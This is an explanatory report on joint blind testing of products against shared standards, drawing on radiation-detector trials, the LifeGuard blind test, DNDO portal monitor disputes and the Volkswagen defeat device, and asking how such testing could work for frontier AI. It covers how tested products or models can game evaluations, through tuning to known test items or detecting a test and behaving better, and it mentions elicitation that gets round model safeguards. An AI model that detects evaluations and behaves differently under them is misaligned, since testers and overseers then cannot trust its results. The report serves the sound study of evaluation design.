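# Joint blind testing of commercial products against shared standards, and whether it could work for frontier AI

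## What this kind of testing consists of

In joint blind testing, two or more public bodies test competing commercial products against the same published standard, withholding whatever knowledge would let the makers, or sometimes the testers, influence the result. They then publish their findings and use them to revise the standard. This helps buyers who cannot easily compare the products themselves. Suppose a border agency wants to equip its officers with pocket-sized radiation detectors. A dozen makers offer one, but each has tested its own product with a radioactive source, distance and background level of its own choosing, so the agency cannot compare their figures. It cannot easily run its own tests either, because it would need a range of radioactive sources and a laboratory equipped to handle them, so in practice it has only the makers' claims.

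### The five features

Joint blind testing combines a shared standard, several testing bodies, blindness, independence from the maker, and published findings that feed back into the standard. A test campaign can have some of these features without the others.

A standard is a published document in which makers, users and experts have agreed what a product must do and how to test it. Its performance requirements set the pass marks, and its test methods give the procedure for each measurement. The pass marks are based on how the product is used in the field. An officer scanning a crowd with a radiation detector, for example, has to stop the right person, who may already have walked on if the detector reacts late. Most of the detector standards therefore require an alarm within 2 seconds of exposure to the source, according to the *Illicit Trafficking Radiation Assessment Program (ITRAP+10)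 Test campaign summary report* (2016) from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

A standard can specify how a product must perform or how it must be designed. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), illustrates the difference with a water pipe. A performance standard sets the pressure that the pipe must withstand, and the maker may use any material that meets it. A design standard requires copper of a given gauge and diameter. Performance standards suit comparative testing better because they let a laboratory judge products that work in different ways, or whose workings the maker keeps secret. A performance standard can still leave out something important. The primer gives the example of a standard that covers the cord of a coffee pot but not the heating element, and so gives no basis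 for confidence that the pot is electrically safe.

In a joint trial, two or more independent bodies design, run and analyse the tests together, as European and American laboratories did in ITRAP+10, which tested 79 models of radiation detector. Sharing the work spreads the cost and also exposes the laboratories' own mistakes. If an instrument passes in one laboratory and fails in another, something is wrong with the test method, one of the laboratories or the consistency of the product, and a single laboratory might never have noticed the problem. Governments also cooperate on testing through mutual recognition, which has nearly the opposite aim. Each side accepts results from the other's laboratories so that nobody has to test the product twice.

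A trial is blind when someone who could influence the result lacks the information they would need to do so. Who that is depends on the product. The organisers of a blind detector trial would not tell the officer which suitcase holds the source, because an officer who knew would probably linger over it. In AI testing the concern is mainly the developer, because a model trained on the test questions can score well by recalling the answers. Testers can prevent this by using sequestered data, which are test items the developer never sees. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reported that NIST built an AI evaluation programme on that principle in 2026. The standard itself can still be public, since a maker can know that the alarm must sound within 2 seconds without knowing which source will set it off, or when.

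A test is independent if the tester has no stake in the result, and blind if the people involved don't know which product is which. A maker's own laboratory could therefore run a blind trial, and an independent laboratory could run one that isn't blind. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of the leading AI companies, argues for independence on familiar grounds. It warns against relying on companies "grading their own homework", a practice with a poor record in other industries.

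Publishing the results lets buyers see where each product falls short and gives makers a reason to fix it. It also helps the committee behind the standard, which can rewrite a clause if a trial shows that two laboratories interpreted the same test method differently or that no product on the market meets a requirement. The international definition of a standard that Carnahan and Phelps quote already provides for revision "as necessary to keep pace with the state of the art", and joint trials supply evidence about which revisions to make.

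### Who does the testing

Conformity assessment is the general term for showing that a product, process, organisation or person meets specified requirements. People in the field classify testers by their relation to the product. NIST's *Conformity Assessment Basics* lists three parties plus the government.

The first party is the supplier. A detector maker carries out a first-party assessment when it times its own instrument's alarm and signs a declaration that the instrument conforms. Carnahan and Phelps consider such a declaration suitable where a failure would do little harm, where the law penalises makers who sell failing products, or where those products can be removed from the market. The second party is the buyer or user, such as a border agency that tries out a few detectors before placing a large order. A third party is independent of both. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission,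 for instance, requires makers of children's products to have them tested by independent laboratories. Governments have a separate role where regulation is involved. The US Department of Agriculture itself inspects meat and poultry for compliance with labelling and packaging requirements, while the Occupational Safety and Health Administration recognises and audits private laboratories that assess workplace products.

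In *Conformity Assessment Considerations for Federal Agencies*, Carnahan and Phelps (2018) advise agencies to decide how independent the tester should be by weighing the risk that a product fails its requirements against what it costs everyone concerned to show that it meets them. Risk here means how bad the consequences would be and how often they would probably occur. The result is an estimate that depends on practical questions, including whether the industry has a record of conforming, whether liability deters bad products, and whether there is a scientific method for determining conformity. It is much harder to assume that such a method exists for AI than for detectors.

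A joint government campaign does not quite fit the scheme. A public laboratory does not sell detectors, but the state that runs it buys them, and the international definitions class a tester with a user's interest in the product as a second party. This matters little to a buyer elsewhere, because the arrangement requires independence only from the maker, and a government that needs a working detector has good reason to test it honestly.

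### Certification, benchmarks, audits and red teaming

Certification ends in a formal statement by a third party that a product has met specified requirements. Testing can supply the evidence for that statement but does not include it. A joint trial compares many products and ends in a description of what each can and cannot do, which may serve a buyer better than a list of passes. The Joint Research Centre points out that some uses do not need an instrument that meets every clause of a standard; an agency that works indoors can accept a detector that fails in the rain. For AI, certification has looked some way off. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, judged the science too young to support confident assurances that a system is safe. That judgement dates from before February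 2025, when the institute took its present name, so it is old by the standards of the field.

A public benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, open to anyone who wants to run it. It yields a score and usually a ranking, but no agreed pass mark. If a model answers 70% of a set of biology questions correctly, the benchmark doesn't establish whether 70% is dangerous, or good enough for a hospital to rely on. Comparison helps somewhat. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a ten-member group of government testing bodies, recommends baselines such as human performance, so that a reader can tell whether a score of 10% is strong or poor. To turn a baseline into a requirement, someone would still have to decide how far above or below it a product may fall, and get makers and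 users to agree. A benchmark is perhaps best thought of as a candidate test method that a standard could adopt. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes benchmarks as a common measuring instrument, useful when time or expertise is short, but says they cannot meet every objective an evaluator might have.

An audit examines an organisation as well as its product. The auditor checks records, statements and other information to establish whether the organisation has met its requirements. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to examine a company's information security, how it makes safety decisions, and the models it uses internally but never sells. They argue that a sound test of one model can still give a false impression of the risk from the company as a whole. Such an audit requires deep access to non-public information. A product trial requires much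 less, and a trial of a detector requires little more than the instrument and its manual.

In red teaming, experts act as attackers or determined users and try to make the system do something it should not, or something nobody knew it could. UK AISI describes two versions of expert red teaming. In one, the expert works through the known steps of a scenario, such as a particular crime, and checks how much the model helps. In the other, the expert starts from a broad goal ("make a lot of money") and sees how far the model gets. Both can reveal things a fixed test would miss. But the experts usually try each scenario only once, and what they find depends on who they are and how long they persist, so the results don't provide a common scale for comparing two products.

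### The terms of AI testing

The AI models discussed here are large language models, programs that produce text, computer code or commands using weights, the many numbers set during training. Definitions of a frontier model vary. Brundage and colleagues use "frontier" for general-purpose AI that performs at least as well as the best did a year ago. By that definition, a model can leave the category without changing, because better ones appear. It is easier to write a standard for a class such as pocket-sized radiation detectors, which stay in the class however old they get.

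A capability evaluation measures how well a model performs certain tasks. A propensity evaluation measures how the model tends to behave when it isn't being asked to do its best, and a human uplift study measures how much the model helps a person compared with, for example, an internet search. Even the basic terms are not settled. The International Network calls a single set of tasks an "evaluation" and notes that others call it a "benchmark", keeping "evaluation" for the testing activity as a whole. The second usage is clearer.

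A model is tested with a harness, the software around it that gives it tools, memory and instructions, for instance by letting it search the web or by feeding its output back to it for another attempt. Many evaluators call this a "scaffold". The word "harness" comes from software testing, where, according to *What makes a harness a harness* (2026), it meant the scripts and stand-in components that run a program under controlled conditions. In AI testing, the choice of harness affects what the test measures. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes one set-up in which the harness makes all the critical decisions while the model fills in slots in a template, and another in which the model does everything itself, including submitting the results. The same score means different things in the two cases, and the paper argues that nobody can interpret a score without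 knowing which set-up produced it. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) likewise argues that published scores generally mix what the model can do with what the scaffold lets it do.

Elicitation is a tester's effort to bring out a model's best performance. The tester may reword the instructions, allow the model more computation per answer, give it extra training on similar tasks or get round the safeguards that make it refuse. Too little effort makes a capable model look weak. Adjusting the set-up on the questions that count towards the final score makes a model look stronger than it is, because the set-up is then fitted to those questions. The International Network therefore tells evaluators to adjust the set-up on one set of questions and report results on another that they have not looked at.

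A snapshot is one fixed version of a model, with its weights and settings unchanged. The International Network wants evaluators to record the model version, the settings and the company that served the model, because two providers can run nominally the same model with materially different capabilities. The snapshot that a laboratory tested may also not be what a customer uses a month later. Developers adjust the model and the software around it, and Brundage and colleagues expect some conclusions about an AI system to become misleading within days or weeks. The most obvious objection to joint blind testing of AI is therefore that capabilities are too unstable to test in this way. This objection affects some features of the arrangement more than others, since a committee that takes years to agree on a pass mark has a different problem from a laboratory that must keep its questions secret.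 Each of the five features therefore has to be assessed separately for frontier models.

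## Testing products against a shared standard: the radiation-detector trials

Governments have twice run large comparative trials of commercial radiation detectors, first in Austria in the late 1990s and then at European and American laboratories between 2011 and 2014. The later trial, ITRAP+10, is close to a full example of joint blind testing against shared standards, although there is little sign that it was blind.

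### The Austrian trials

Radioactive material sometimes crosses borders because someone smuggles it, and sometimes because a lost source has ended up in scrap metal. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) proposed a pilot study of equipment for detecting it at borders, and the Austrian government paid for the study (Beck, Schmitzer et al., *ITRAP*, 2001). The Austrian Research Centers at Seibersdorf ran it as the Illicit Trafficking Radiation Assessment Program (ITRAP).

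Beck and Duftschmid (1999), a summary also titled *ITRAP*, set out a three-phase plan. From May 1998 the laboratory tested equipment already on the market. Instruments that passed would then spend a year at Nickelsdorf, a major crossing on the Hungarian border, or at Vienna airport, where border officers could learn how much training and maintenance the instruments required. Finally, experts, users and makers would use the results to write realistic performance requirements.

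RAE Systems, one of the makers, later published the pass marks in *ITRAP Certification of Radiation Monitors* (2003). A pocket detector had to alarm at a dose rate of 1 microsievert per hour, five times the level at which the laboratory counted false alarms. It could miss the source in no more than 100 of 10,000 trials and give no more than 10 false alarms in 120 hours. By its own account, RAE Systems made the only pocket instruments that passed every test. The results came out only as a pass or a fail, so a buyer could not have learned whether a rejected model had missed the source or merely broken when dropped.

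The study did improve the products. *Experiences from the ITRAP Pilot Study* (Schmitzer and Beck, 2001) reports that 23 companies participated and many upgraded their equipment. *Technological Challenges in combating the trafficking in nuclear and other radioactive material* (Schmitzer, 2002) reports that makers corrected some weaknesses before the study ended. This was good for border posts, but it means some products changed while the laboratory was still testing them. Schmitzer thought the hand-held devices for identifying radioactive materials needed the most further work, and the later campaign gave little reason to doubt this.

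### How the two sides organised ITRAP+10

The European Commission's home affairs department launched ITRAP+10. The Commission's research centre carried it out with the Domestic Nuclear Detection Office (DNDO), part of the US Department of Homeland Security. The US Department of Energy and the IAEA joined them.

Testing ran from 2011 to 2014 at four sites: the Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest and Savannah River national laboratories in the United States, and the Commission's laboratory at Ispra in Italy. NIST and several other laboratories analysed the data and wrote reports. The Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University helped check the data.

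The instruments fell into nine classes. Personal radiation detectors are pocket-sized and only alarm, while a spectroscopic version also identifies the radioactive material. One class of hand-held search instrument detects gamma rays and another detects neutrons. Officers normally use a hand-held identification device after another instrument has alarmed. The remaining classes were backpacks, vehicle-mounted systems, and two kinds of portal monitor, the large fixed installations that people or vehicles pass through at a border.

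The partners tested 79 models. The Joint Research Centre counts 24 manufacturers, but the Nuclear Security Summit's *Fact Sheet* on American participation gives 26, as does the list at the back of the centre's own report. The counts for the nine classes add up to only 72, including some models counted twice because both sides tested them. These discrepancies don't affect the findings much, but they make percentages of "all models tested" unreliable.

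Most classes had two standards, one from the American National Standards Institute and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (ANSI/IEEE) and one from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Where the two differed, the summary report applied the stricter requirement. The backpack standard was still a draft.

The organisers asked for three units of each small model, though some makers could supply only one or two. They tested a single unit of each large model. In most of the published tables, a small model passed if at least two of its three units passed.

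Money and voluntary participation limited what the laboratories could do. Ispra ran only the radiological tests, so the results on heat, water, vibration and radio interference come from the American side alone. Makers could also decline tests, and two of the four backpacks in the American trials skipped the environmental and mechanical tests at the maker's request. A third took its mechanical shock test at 4 g instead of the specified 50 g, also at the maker's request, but the table still lists a pass, with a footnote.

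The American side drew up a common lexicon of test terms in May 2011, but the Joint Research Centre acknowledges that European and American laboratories sometimes interpreted a test method differently and made slightly different measurements. The laboratories also had different radioactive sources. In the tests of spectroscopic portals, the source standing in for plutonium was about 4.5 times as strong for some instruments as for others, and the instruments tested with the stronger source generally detected it more consistently. The results therefore don't show whether those portals were better or had an easier test. A later round robin examined how well measurements agreed between laboratories.

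### From a need in the field to a test

Many of the performance requirements came from problems people had at work. For example, officers found that their personal detectors went off when a mobile phone was about to receive a call, so the standards committee required detectors to keep working normally in a strong radio field. A laboratory checks this by sweeping through the relevant frequencies and watching the readings. Eight of the nine personal detectors tested this way failed, so the requirement had evidently not eliminated the problem.

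The 2-second limit on time to alarm came from the need to stop the right person in a crowd. To test it, the laboratory moves a source in front of the detector in less than half a second and times the alarm. It repeats this with low-, medium- and high-energy gamma sources (americium-241, caesium-137 and cobalt-60) and at two levels of background radiation.

Because people in a crowd walk past a detector rather than suddenly appearing in front of it, the laboratories also moved the sources past the personal detectors at half a metre per second, which the standards did not require. Five of the fourteen had trouble detecting two of the three sources. A detector alarms based on how its current reading compares with the background, so if a source approaches gradually, the instrument may treat the rising radiation as background and not alarm. Another test checked for this problem, and all fourteen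 personal detectors alarmed when a gamma source approached at a tenth of a metre per second.

Officers stop paying attention to an instrument that keeps giving false alarms, and they have to do a search after each one. The standards therefore limit the false-alarm rate, and the limit depends on how the instrument will be used. To check the rate, testers leave the instrument running in steady background radiation and count the alarms.

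One model of gamma search detector gave 9 false alarms in 30 instrument-hours, from three units running for ten hours each. That is 0.3 per hour, against a limit of 1 per hour, but the true rate could be higher if the count was low by chance. If false alarms occur at random at a constant average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. The 95% upper bound is then the rate at which 9 or fewer false alarms would occur in 30 hours only 5% of the time. That rate corresponds to an expected count of about 15.7, or 0.52 per hour, which is still well below the limit.

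A neutron alarm calls for a much more serious response than a gamma alarm, because few ordinary sources emit neutrons and their presence may indicate material for a nuclear weapon, such as plutonium. Some neutron detectors also react to intense gamma radiation, so a hospital patient who has recently received a radioactive medicine could set off a false neutron alarm at a border. The standards therefore require that gamma radiation alone not set off the neutron alarm. The laboratory tests this by exposing the instrument to a gamma source at 100 microsieverts per hour. For many instruments, it then adds a neutron source and checks that the alarm sounds, because an instrument that never detects neutrons would otherwise pass.

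### How the instruments performed

The table gives results for three of the nine classes, counted from the Joint Research Centre's tables. Three models appear twice among the fourteen personal detectors because laboratories on both sides tested them. The denominators vary because some instruments had no neutron sensor or were not put through the test.

| Class | Requirement | Instruments that met it |
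|---|---|---|
| Personal detectors | Alarm within 2 seconds, low-energy gamma | 11 of 14 |
| Personal detectors | Alarm within 2 seconds, medium-energy gamma | 13 of 14 |
| Personal detectors | Alarm within 2 seconds, high-energy gamma | 4 of 14 |
| Personal detectors | Alarm within 2 seconds, neutrons | 0 of 7 |
| Personal detectors | No neutron alarm from gamma alone | 2 of 6 |
| Identification devices | Alarm within 2 seconds, medium-energy gamma | 5 of 15 |
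| Identification devices | Alarm within 2 seconds, neutrons (bare source) | 0 of 13 |
| Identification devices | No neutron alarm from gamma alone | 8 of 13 |
| Portal monitors | Alarm in at least 59 of 60 passes, every gamma source at every height | 3 of 10 |
| Portal monitors | Alarm in at least 59 of 60 passes, neutrons (bare source, middle height) | 7 of 8 |
| Portal monitors | No neutron alarm from gamma alone | 5 of 5 |

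The personal detectors were good at detecting common gamma sources but poor at nearly everything involving neutrons. Some took about 20 seconds to respond to a neutron source, and in many trials they didn't respond at all. They also measured dose inaccurately. The standards allow a reading to differ from the reference value by 30%, and no personal detector stayed within that range at every intensity of the low-energy source. Uncertainty in the reference value probably doesn't explain this. In *Test Report-Exposure and Ambient dose Equivalent Rate Measurements*, Pibida, Minniti and colleagues checked two instruments in support of the campaign and found that the instruments' response varied with the exposure rate by only about 8%. Most of the detectors also had trouble at 50°C.

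Most of the identification devices narrowly missed the 2-second limit for gamma-ray alarms, taking less than 3 seconds, but the slowest took 28. Neutron alarms took up to 49 seconds. The devices generally identified industrial sources and highly enriched uranium correctly, but most had trouble with medical sources and weapons-grade plutonium, and confusing those two is about the worst mistake such a device can make.

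The portal monitors were better at detecting neutrons, as long as the source was bare. When the laboratories surrounded it with plastic, which slows neutrons, only one portal met the requirement at the middle height. The portals also contain neutron-slowing material, and the Joint Research Centre suspects that the two together slowed the neutrons too much. False alarms were rare on most portals, but one produced 249 in 5,475 passes without a source. At that rate, a crossing would needlessly stop about one vehicle in 22.

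No instrument met every requirement of its standard, partly because there were so many requirements. A portal had to alarm on at least 59 of 60 passes for each combination of six kinds of gamma source and three heights. If it has probability p of detecting the source on each pass, its chance of meeting the mark for one combination is p⁶⁰ + 60p⁵⁹(1 − p), which is about 88% when p is 99% and about 46% when p is 97%. If p is 99% for all 18 combinations and the results are independent, the portal has only about a 10% chance of meeting every mark, so even a very good portal would usually fail at least one. But chance cannot explain why a personal detector takes 20 seconds to detect neutrons, so how badly an instrument failed matters as well as how often.

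The other general finding was that units of the same model could behave quite differently. Three units of one spectroscopic personal detector gave 12, 15 and 55 false gamma alarms in the same ten-hour test. One unit of another model failed to identify any radioactive material, while the others did well. For one gamma search detector, two units always alarmed within 3 seconds of exposure to a low-energy source, and the third exceeded that limit in 70% of trials. The published table lists this result as a pass because only two of the three units had to meet the limit.

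A buyer who orders a hundred of these detectors would want to know about that third unit. Testing three units showed that one unit's results may not represent the model, though three are too few to estimate how many in a production run will be faulty. The campaign could not measure this variation for portals and vehicle-mounted systems because it tested only one unit of each model.

### What changed in the standards

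After the campaign, the committees revised several of the ANSI/IEEE and IEC standards. They mainly described the test methods in more detail, so that different laboratories would carry them out in the same way. They also added information about tolerances (how far a test set-up may depart from its specification), measurement uncertainty, and which statistical methods to use.

Some of the odd results show why this was necessary. One spectroscopic personal detector was slow to alarm at a high-energy source, apparently because the laboratory had repeated the exposures before the instrument could readjust to the background. In other tests, the laboratory compared an instrument's neutron readings before and after exposing it to heat or vibration. The neutron source was so weak that the readings fluctuated anyway, and nobody could tell whether a change came from the heat or vibration or from chance.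 An instrument could therefore fail because of how the laboratory tested it. To reduce the risk of rejecting a good instrument, the Joint Research Centre recommends a reproducible radiation field and small statistical variation.

The laboratories also stopped reviewing video footage to see when an instrument alarmed and instead used visual and vibration sensors to record the response. The Joint Research Centre concluded that laboratories need accreditation and regular comparisons of their results, and that committees should try out their requirements and test methods before publishing them.

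The committees also altered a few requirements and test methods to take account of what instruments on the market could do. This change is harder to judge, but there is a reasonable case for it. A requirement that every product fails does not help a buyer choose between them, and an agency that insists on it cannot buy anything. The committee may also have set the requirement without checking that any product could meet it. The earlier Austrian study also aimed for realistic requirements, and its organisers set the test criteria together with the manufacturers.

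On the other hand, officers need a quick result even if the available detectors are slow. The pedestrian portal tests assume a walking speed of 1.2 metres per second. At that speed a person carrying a source gets 2.4 metres away in 2 seconds, 3.6 metres in 3 seconds, and 24 metres in 20. Allowing an extra second might be sensible for an identification device, since officers normally use it after another instrument has alarmed. Allowing 20 seconds for a neutron alarm on a personal detector would defeat the purpose of the requirement. Makers also help to write these standards, and an easier pass mark is in their interest. Several makers fixed some faults during the trial in Austria, and lowering a requirement too soon removes a reason for them to try.

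Readers cannot tell from the public account which of these happened, because the Joint Research Centre does not identify the altered requirements. Its description fits both minor corrections and substantial concessions. The answer matters beyond one trial because other documents build on these standards. For example, the border-monitoring standard from ISO (2025) refers to IEC standards for the minimum performance of detection equipment.

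### How blind the trials were

The Joint Research Centre describes no blinding. The makers could read the standards, which specify the sources and how to present them, and they configured their own instruments before testing began. The organisers knew which product they were testing, and nothing in the published account suggests that they hid this from the people who ran the tests or analysed the data. Automatic recording of alarms may have left less room for an observer's judgement, but it is a different safeguard from blinding. On this evidence, ITRAP+10 was an independent joint trial with an open test, and it would be wrong to cite it as a success for blind testing.

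The openness probably did less harm here than it would in a test of knowledge. A maker who knows that caesium-137 is coming still has to build an instrument that detects it. Lowering the alarm threshold makes detection more likely but also produces more false alarms, and because the laboratory counts those too, the maker has less to gain from tuning. Only one backpack in the American trials detected neutron sources with any regularity, alarming about half the time. It also gave between 96 and 174 false neutron alarms per unit in ten hours, perhaps because its threshold was very low.

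Makers have more scope to tune identification devices to the test. Each device compares what it measures with a stored library of radioactive materials, and a maker who knows the test sources could concentrate on recognising those. When laboratories presented a material from outside the library, only two identification devices reported it as unknown, and the rest named something else. An instrument tuned to a known list might do this, but so would one with a weak identification algorithm. Using undisclosed sources, chosen afresh for each trial, would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

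### Who saw the results

The laboratories wrote a vendor report for each instrument, with detailed results of every test. The manufacturers received these reports, government bodies could also get them, and others could ask the Commission's research centre or DNDO for a copy. The public got the summary report, which the two sides presented at the 2016 summit, according to the Nuclear Security Summit's *Fact Sheet* on the joint programme.

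The summary names every model and describes its sensors, but it reports the results by letter, without a key. An ordinary buyer can therefore learn that most personal detectors are slow to respond to neutrons, but not which ones. Outside readers also can't compare the two sides' results for the models that both tested. The anonymity is incomplete, though, because only one of the four vehicle-mounted systems lacked a neutron detector, and readers can identify it by comparing two of the tables. Doing the same for every class would probably narrow down several more.

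Publication was also slow. The European report on personal detectors dates from September 2012, and the public summary from January 2016. The Joint Research Centre expected that makers would by then have improved their instruments in response to the tests, so the models on sale might no longer perform as the tested ones had. It advised agencies not to use the results as their only technical basis for a purchase.

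## Blind trials of devices and fixed software

In ITRAP+10, the makers knew from the standards which radioactive sources to expect. Trials called "blind" differ in what the tester conceals and from whom, and there are four main possibilities.

| Who must not know | What the tester conceals | What could go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| The maker | The test items | The maker tunes the product to those items |
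| The operator | The right answer | The operator finds what they expect to find |
| The analyst | Whose product gave which result | The analyst settles doubtful cases in favour of one product |
| The product | That a test is under way | The product behaves better than it does in use |

A trial can have any of these protections without the others.

### Hiding the answer from the operator

In the late 1990s DielectroKinetic Laboratories (DKL) sold the LifeGuard, a hand-held device that supposedly detected living people through any material, at up to 500 metres for some models. It cost between $6,000 and $15,000. The device was a small black box with an antenna, a laser pointer and some electronics, and it swung freely on a handle. Slight hand movements can turn a box mounted this way, so an operator who knows where someone is hiding may point it there without meaning to.

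The US Department of Energy asked Sandia National Laboratories to find out whether the device worked. On 20 March 1998 the investigators set out five large plastic crates in a line, 30 feet apart. One person hid in one of the crates, and an operator tried to identify which one from 50 feet away, within the model's published range of 20 metres. The company chose the operator, who was one of its senior managers.

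In the first ten trials everyone could see which crate the person entered, and the operator got all ten right. Someone guessing would do that about once in 10 million attempts. A buyer who saw only these trials might well have been impressed. For the next 25 trials, a set-up manager followed a sealed, randomly generated schedule that told the hidden person which crate to enter. Neither the operator nor the three investigators knew the answer, so no investigator could give it away by a glance. The operator took much longer over each scan and found the person 6 times.

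Guessing would give 5 hits on average. The chance of getting 6 or more by guessing is

P(X ≥ 6) = 1 − Σₖ₌₀⁵ C(25, k) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8²⁵⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.38

so more than a third of guessers would do at least as well. The operator would have needed 9 hits to beat chance at the usual 5% level.

The investigators' report, *Double-blind evaluation of the DKL LifeGuard Model 2* (1998), concluded that the device performed no better than random chance. The 25 trials alone support a slightly weaker conclusion. A device that found the person 42% of the time would still score 6 or fewer in about one series out of 20, so the test could have missed a weak ability, although it was very unlikely to miss the ability DKL advertised. Even a weak ability is physically implausible. DKL claimed that the device sensed the electrical field of a beating heart, but at two beats per second that field would have a wavelength of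 about 93,000 miles, and the antenna was 15 inches long. *Physical Examination DKL LifeGuard Model 3* later found that the unpowered detection module of another model consisted of human hair glued between two pieces of polystyrene.

The operator blamed the sharp edges of the crates for distorting the field. Excuses like this are common after blind trials and are sometimes correct. Here the open trials had already ruled it out, because the crates had caused him no trouble when he knew the answer.

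### Hiding the test items from the maker

The portal monitors in use at American ports in 2007 could detect radiation but could not tell ceramic tiles from highly enriched uranium. The Domestic Nuclear Detection Office (DNDO), which later took part in ITRAP+10, wanted to buy a new type, the advanced spectroscopic portal, that would also identify the radioactive material. The purchase could have cost up to $1.2 billion. Congress would not release money for full-scale procurement until the Secretary of Homeland Security certified that the new monitors would bring a significant increase in operational effectiveness.

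DNDO therefore tested monitors from three makers at the Nevada Test Site in February and March 2007, using real nuclear material. Before the formal tests it held "dry runs" and "dress rehearsals", in which the makers collected data and adjusted their software. In *Combating Nuclear Smuggling*, their testimony for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, Aloise and Rhodes (2007) called the test methods biased because the makers had already set their monitors to identify almost all the materials in the formal tests, and most of the combinations. They pointed out that a smuggler is very unlikely to let the border agency collect data and adjust its monitors in advance.

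Rhodes used candles to explain the problem at the U.S. House of Representatives hearing. Suppose you have to tell whether a second candle stands behind the first. If you already know how bright each candle is, you can subtract the light of the one in front. This is a good way to calibrate an instrument, but it doesn't establish whether the instrument could find a candle that hadn't been measured beforehand. Rhodes accepted rehearsals while a product was still in development but objected to reusing the same materials in the test that would support certification.

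DNDO's reply was partly about how to count the overlap between the rehearsals and the formal tests. Its own diagram showed that 9 of 16 radiation sources and masking materials (56%) had appeared in both. (A masking material is a harmless radioactive substance that can hide a dangerous one.) But Huban Gowadia, an assistant director, said that the rehearsals had covered only 26 of 90 configurations (29%) across the whole test programme. Both figures can be correct, because a configuration also includes such things as the shielding around a source. GAO's criticism, however, concerned the phase of testing that DNDO had originally said would be the only basis for certification, so a count across the whole programme does little to answer it.

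The agency also pointed to the scale of its testing. *Nuclear Terrorism Prevention* (Oxford, 2007), the prepared statement of DNDO's director, listed six kinds of test and about 100,000 runs. More runs reduce the effect of chance, but they don't correct for a maker tuning its monitor to the test materials.

A stronger point in DNDO's reply was that it had also run some blind tests, with 12 combinations of materials that differed from those in the rehearsals and formal tests. It said that neither its own testing officials nor the makers knew which sources to expect. Aloise and Rhodes objected that the tests were not entirely blind, because operators used some of the same nuclear materials every day to calibrate the monitors. They added that DNDO had consulted NIST about the number of runs for the formal tests but not for the blind ones, so GAO didn't know how much statistical confidence to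 place in the results.

The Department of Homeland Security commissioned an independent review. Its chair, Thompson (2008), testified in *Nuclear Smuggling Detection* that the test procedures were not ideal but that his team had found no evidence that they had biased the results or that anyone had manipulated them. Oxford (2008) emphasised in *Nuclear Smuggling Detection* that the team had disagreed with GAO about bias. He also acknowledged that the team had classed the work as developmental testing and had said that independent operational testing had not yet taken place. In the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Lieberman Says Independent Report on DNDO Confirms Earlier Findings*, however, the committee's chairman read the same review as confirming that the testing was unreliable.

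GAO seems to have had the better argument about the design. The makers had practised on the same materials, which was enough to make the results too favourable even without any manipulation. The size of the effect can't be estimated from the public testimony, which includes no comparison of how well the monitors identified rehearsed and unrehearsed materials in otherwise similar tests.

DNDO's plan for the next round, in 2008, barred the makers from helping to run the performance tests. Aloise (2009), in *Combating Nuclear Smuggling*, said that changes like this made the results more credible. In those tests, the new monitors detected certain nuclear materials better than the old ones when the shielding was close to the level in the official guidance, but the advantage shrank when the shielding was somewhat lighter or heavier.

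Then border officers tried one maker's monitors at working crossings, and after two weeks the customs agency suspended the trial because the new monitors were sending more vehicles for a second inspection than the old equipment did. According to Oxford, the new monitors had cut such nuisance alarms by more than a factor of ten in an earlier trial at a New York container terminal. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because the sites differed and the makers had kept revising their software. Concealing the test items could not have revealed the extra alarms, which arose with ordinary traffic. The testing remained in dispute for years, and Nextgov (2011) reported that a National Academy of Sciences committee still found shortcomings that year that weakened any conclusion about how the monitors would perform.

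### Hiding the brand from the analyst

The same trials show why it can matter whether an analyst knows which product is which. DNDO wanted to know whether the new portals would identify materials better than the officers' hand-held devices. The hand-held devices often returned "unknown" (in up to 60% of cases, according to evidence DNDO cited), and someone had to decide how to score that result.

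Under the customs agency's procedures, an officer with an unclear result sends the data to a support laboratory, whose scientists try to resolve it. DNDO left this step out of its formal tests. The review team calculated results for the 13 objects in the first phase under two assumptions. If the laboratory resolved every "unknown", replacing the hand-held devices with the new portals made no difference to the probability of missing a threat. If officers resolved many of them on the spot, the portals appeared to reduce that probability substantially for nine of the objects, in most cases by at least 20 to 30%. The team couldn't draw a conclusion about the other four.

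So the case for the portals depended heavily on a scoring decision made by the office that wanted to buy them. The office had a reasonable argument. Oxford said the laboratory received only about 3,000 alarms a year, whereas the review team's assumption implied at least 40,000, more than the laboratory could handle. This may well be right, but an analyst who hopes one product will win is likely to find arguments for it more convincing than arguments against it.

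To prevent this, a trial can replace the brand names with codes until the analysts have settled every doubtful case. That works best when the products give similar output. Analysts could easily have told a hand-held device from a portal even without labels. When products differ that much, it is probably more useful to write down the scoring rules before anyone sees the data, so that analysts can't choose a rule for the result it gives. Neither precaution shows which rule is correct, which for the "unknown" answers depended on what officers did at the border.

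### Hiding the test from the product

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known example of a product that behaved differently under test. A laboratory measures a car's emissions by running it on rollers while a driver follows a published pattern of speeds. Every car must follow the same pattern for the results to be comparable, but this also makes the test easy to recognise. On rollers, for instance, the driven wheels turn while the steering wheel hardly moves.

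In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing a "defeat device", software that detected emissions tests from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. When it detected a test, the software ran the emission controls fully. On the road it switched to another setting, and the car emitted many times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

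Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by putting portable measuring equipment in the cars and driving them on ordinary roads. They were working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group that wanted to know how clean American diesels were in use. Two of the three cars they measured were Volkswagens, which met the limit on a laboratory's rollers but far exceeded it on the road. The third, from another maker, generally stayed within the limit except on some hilly routes.

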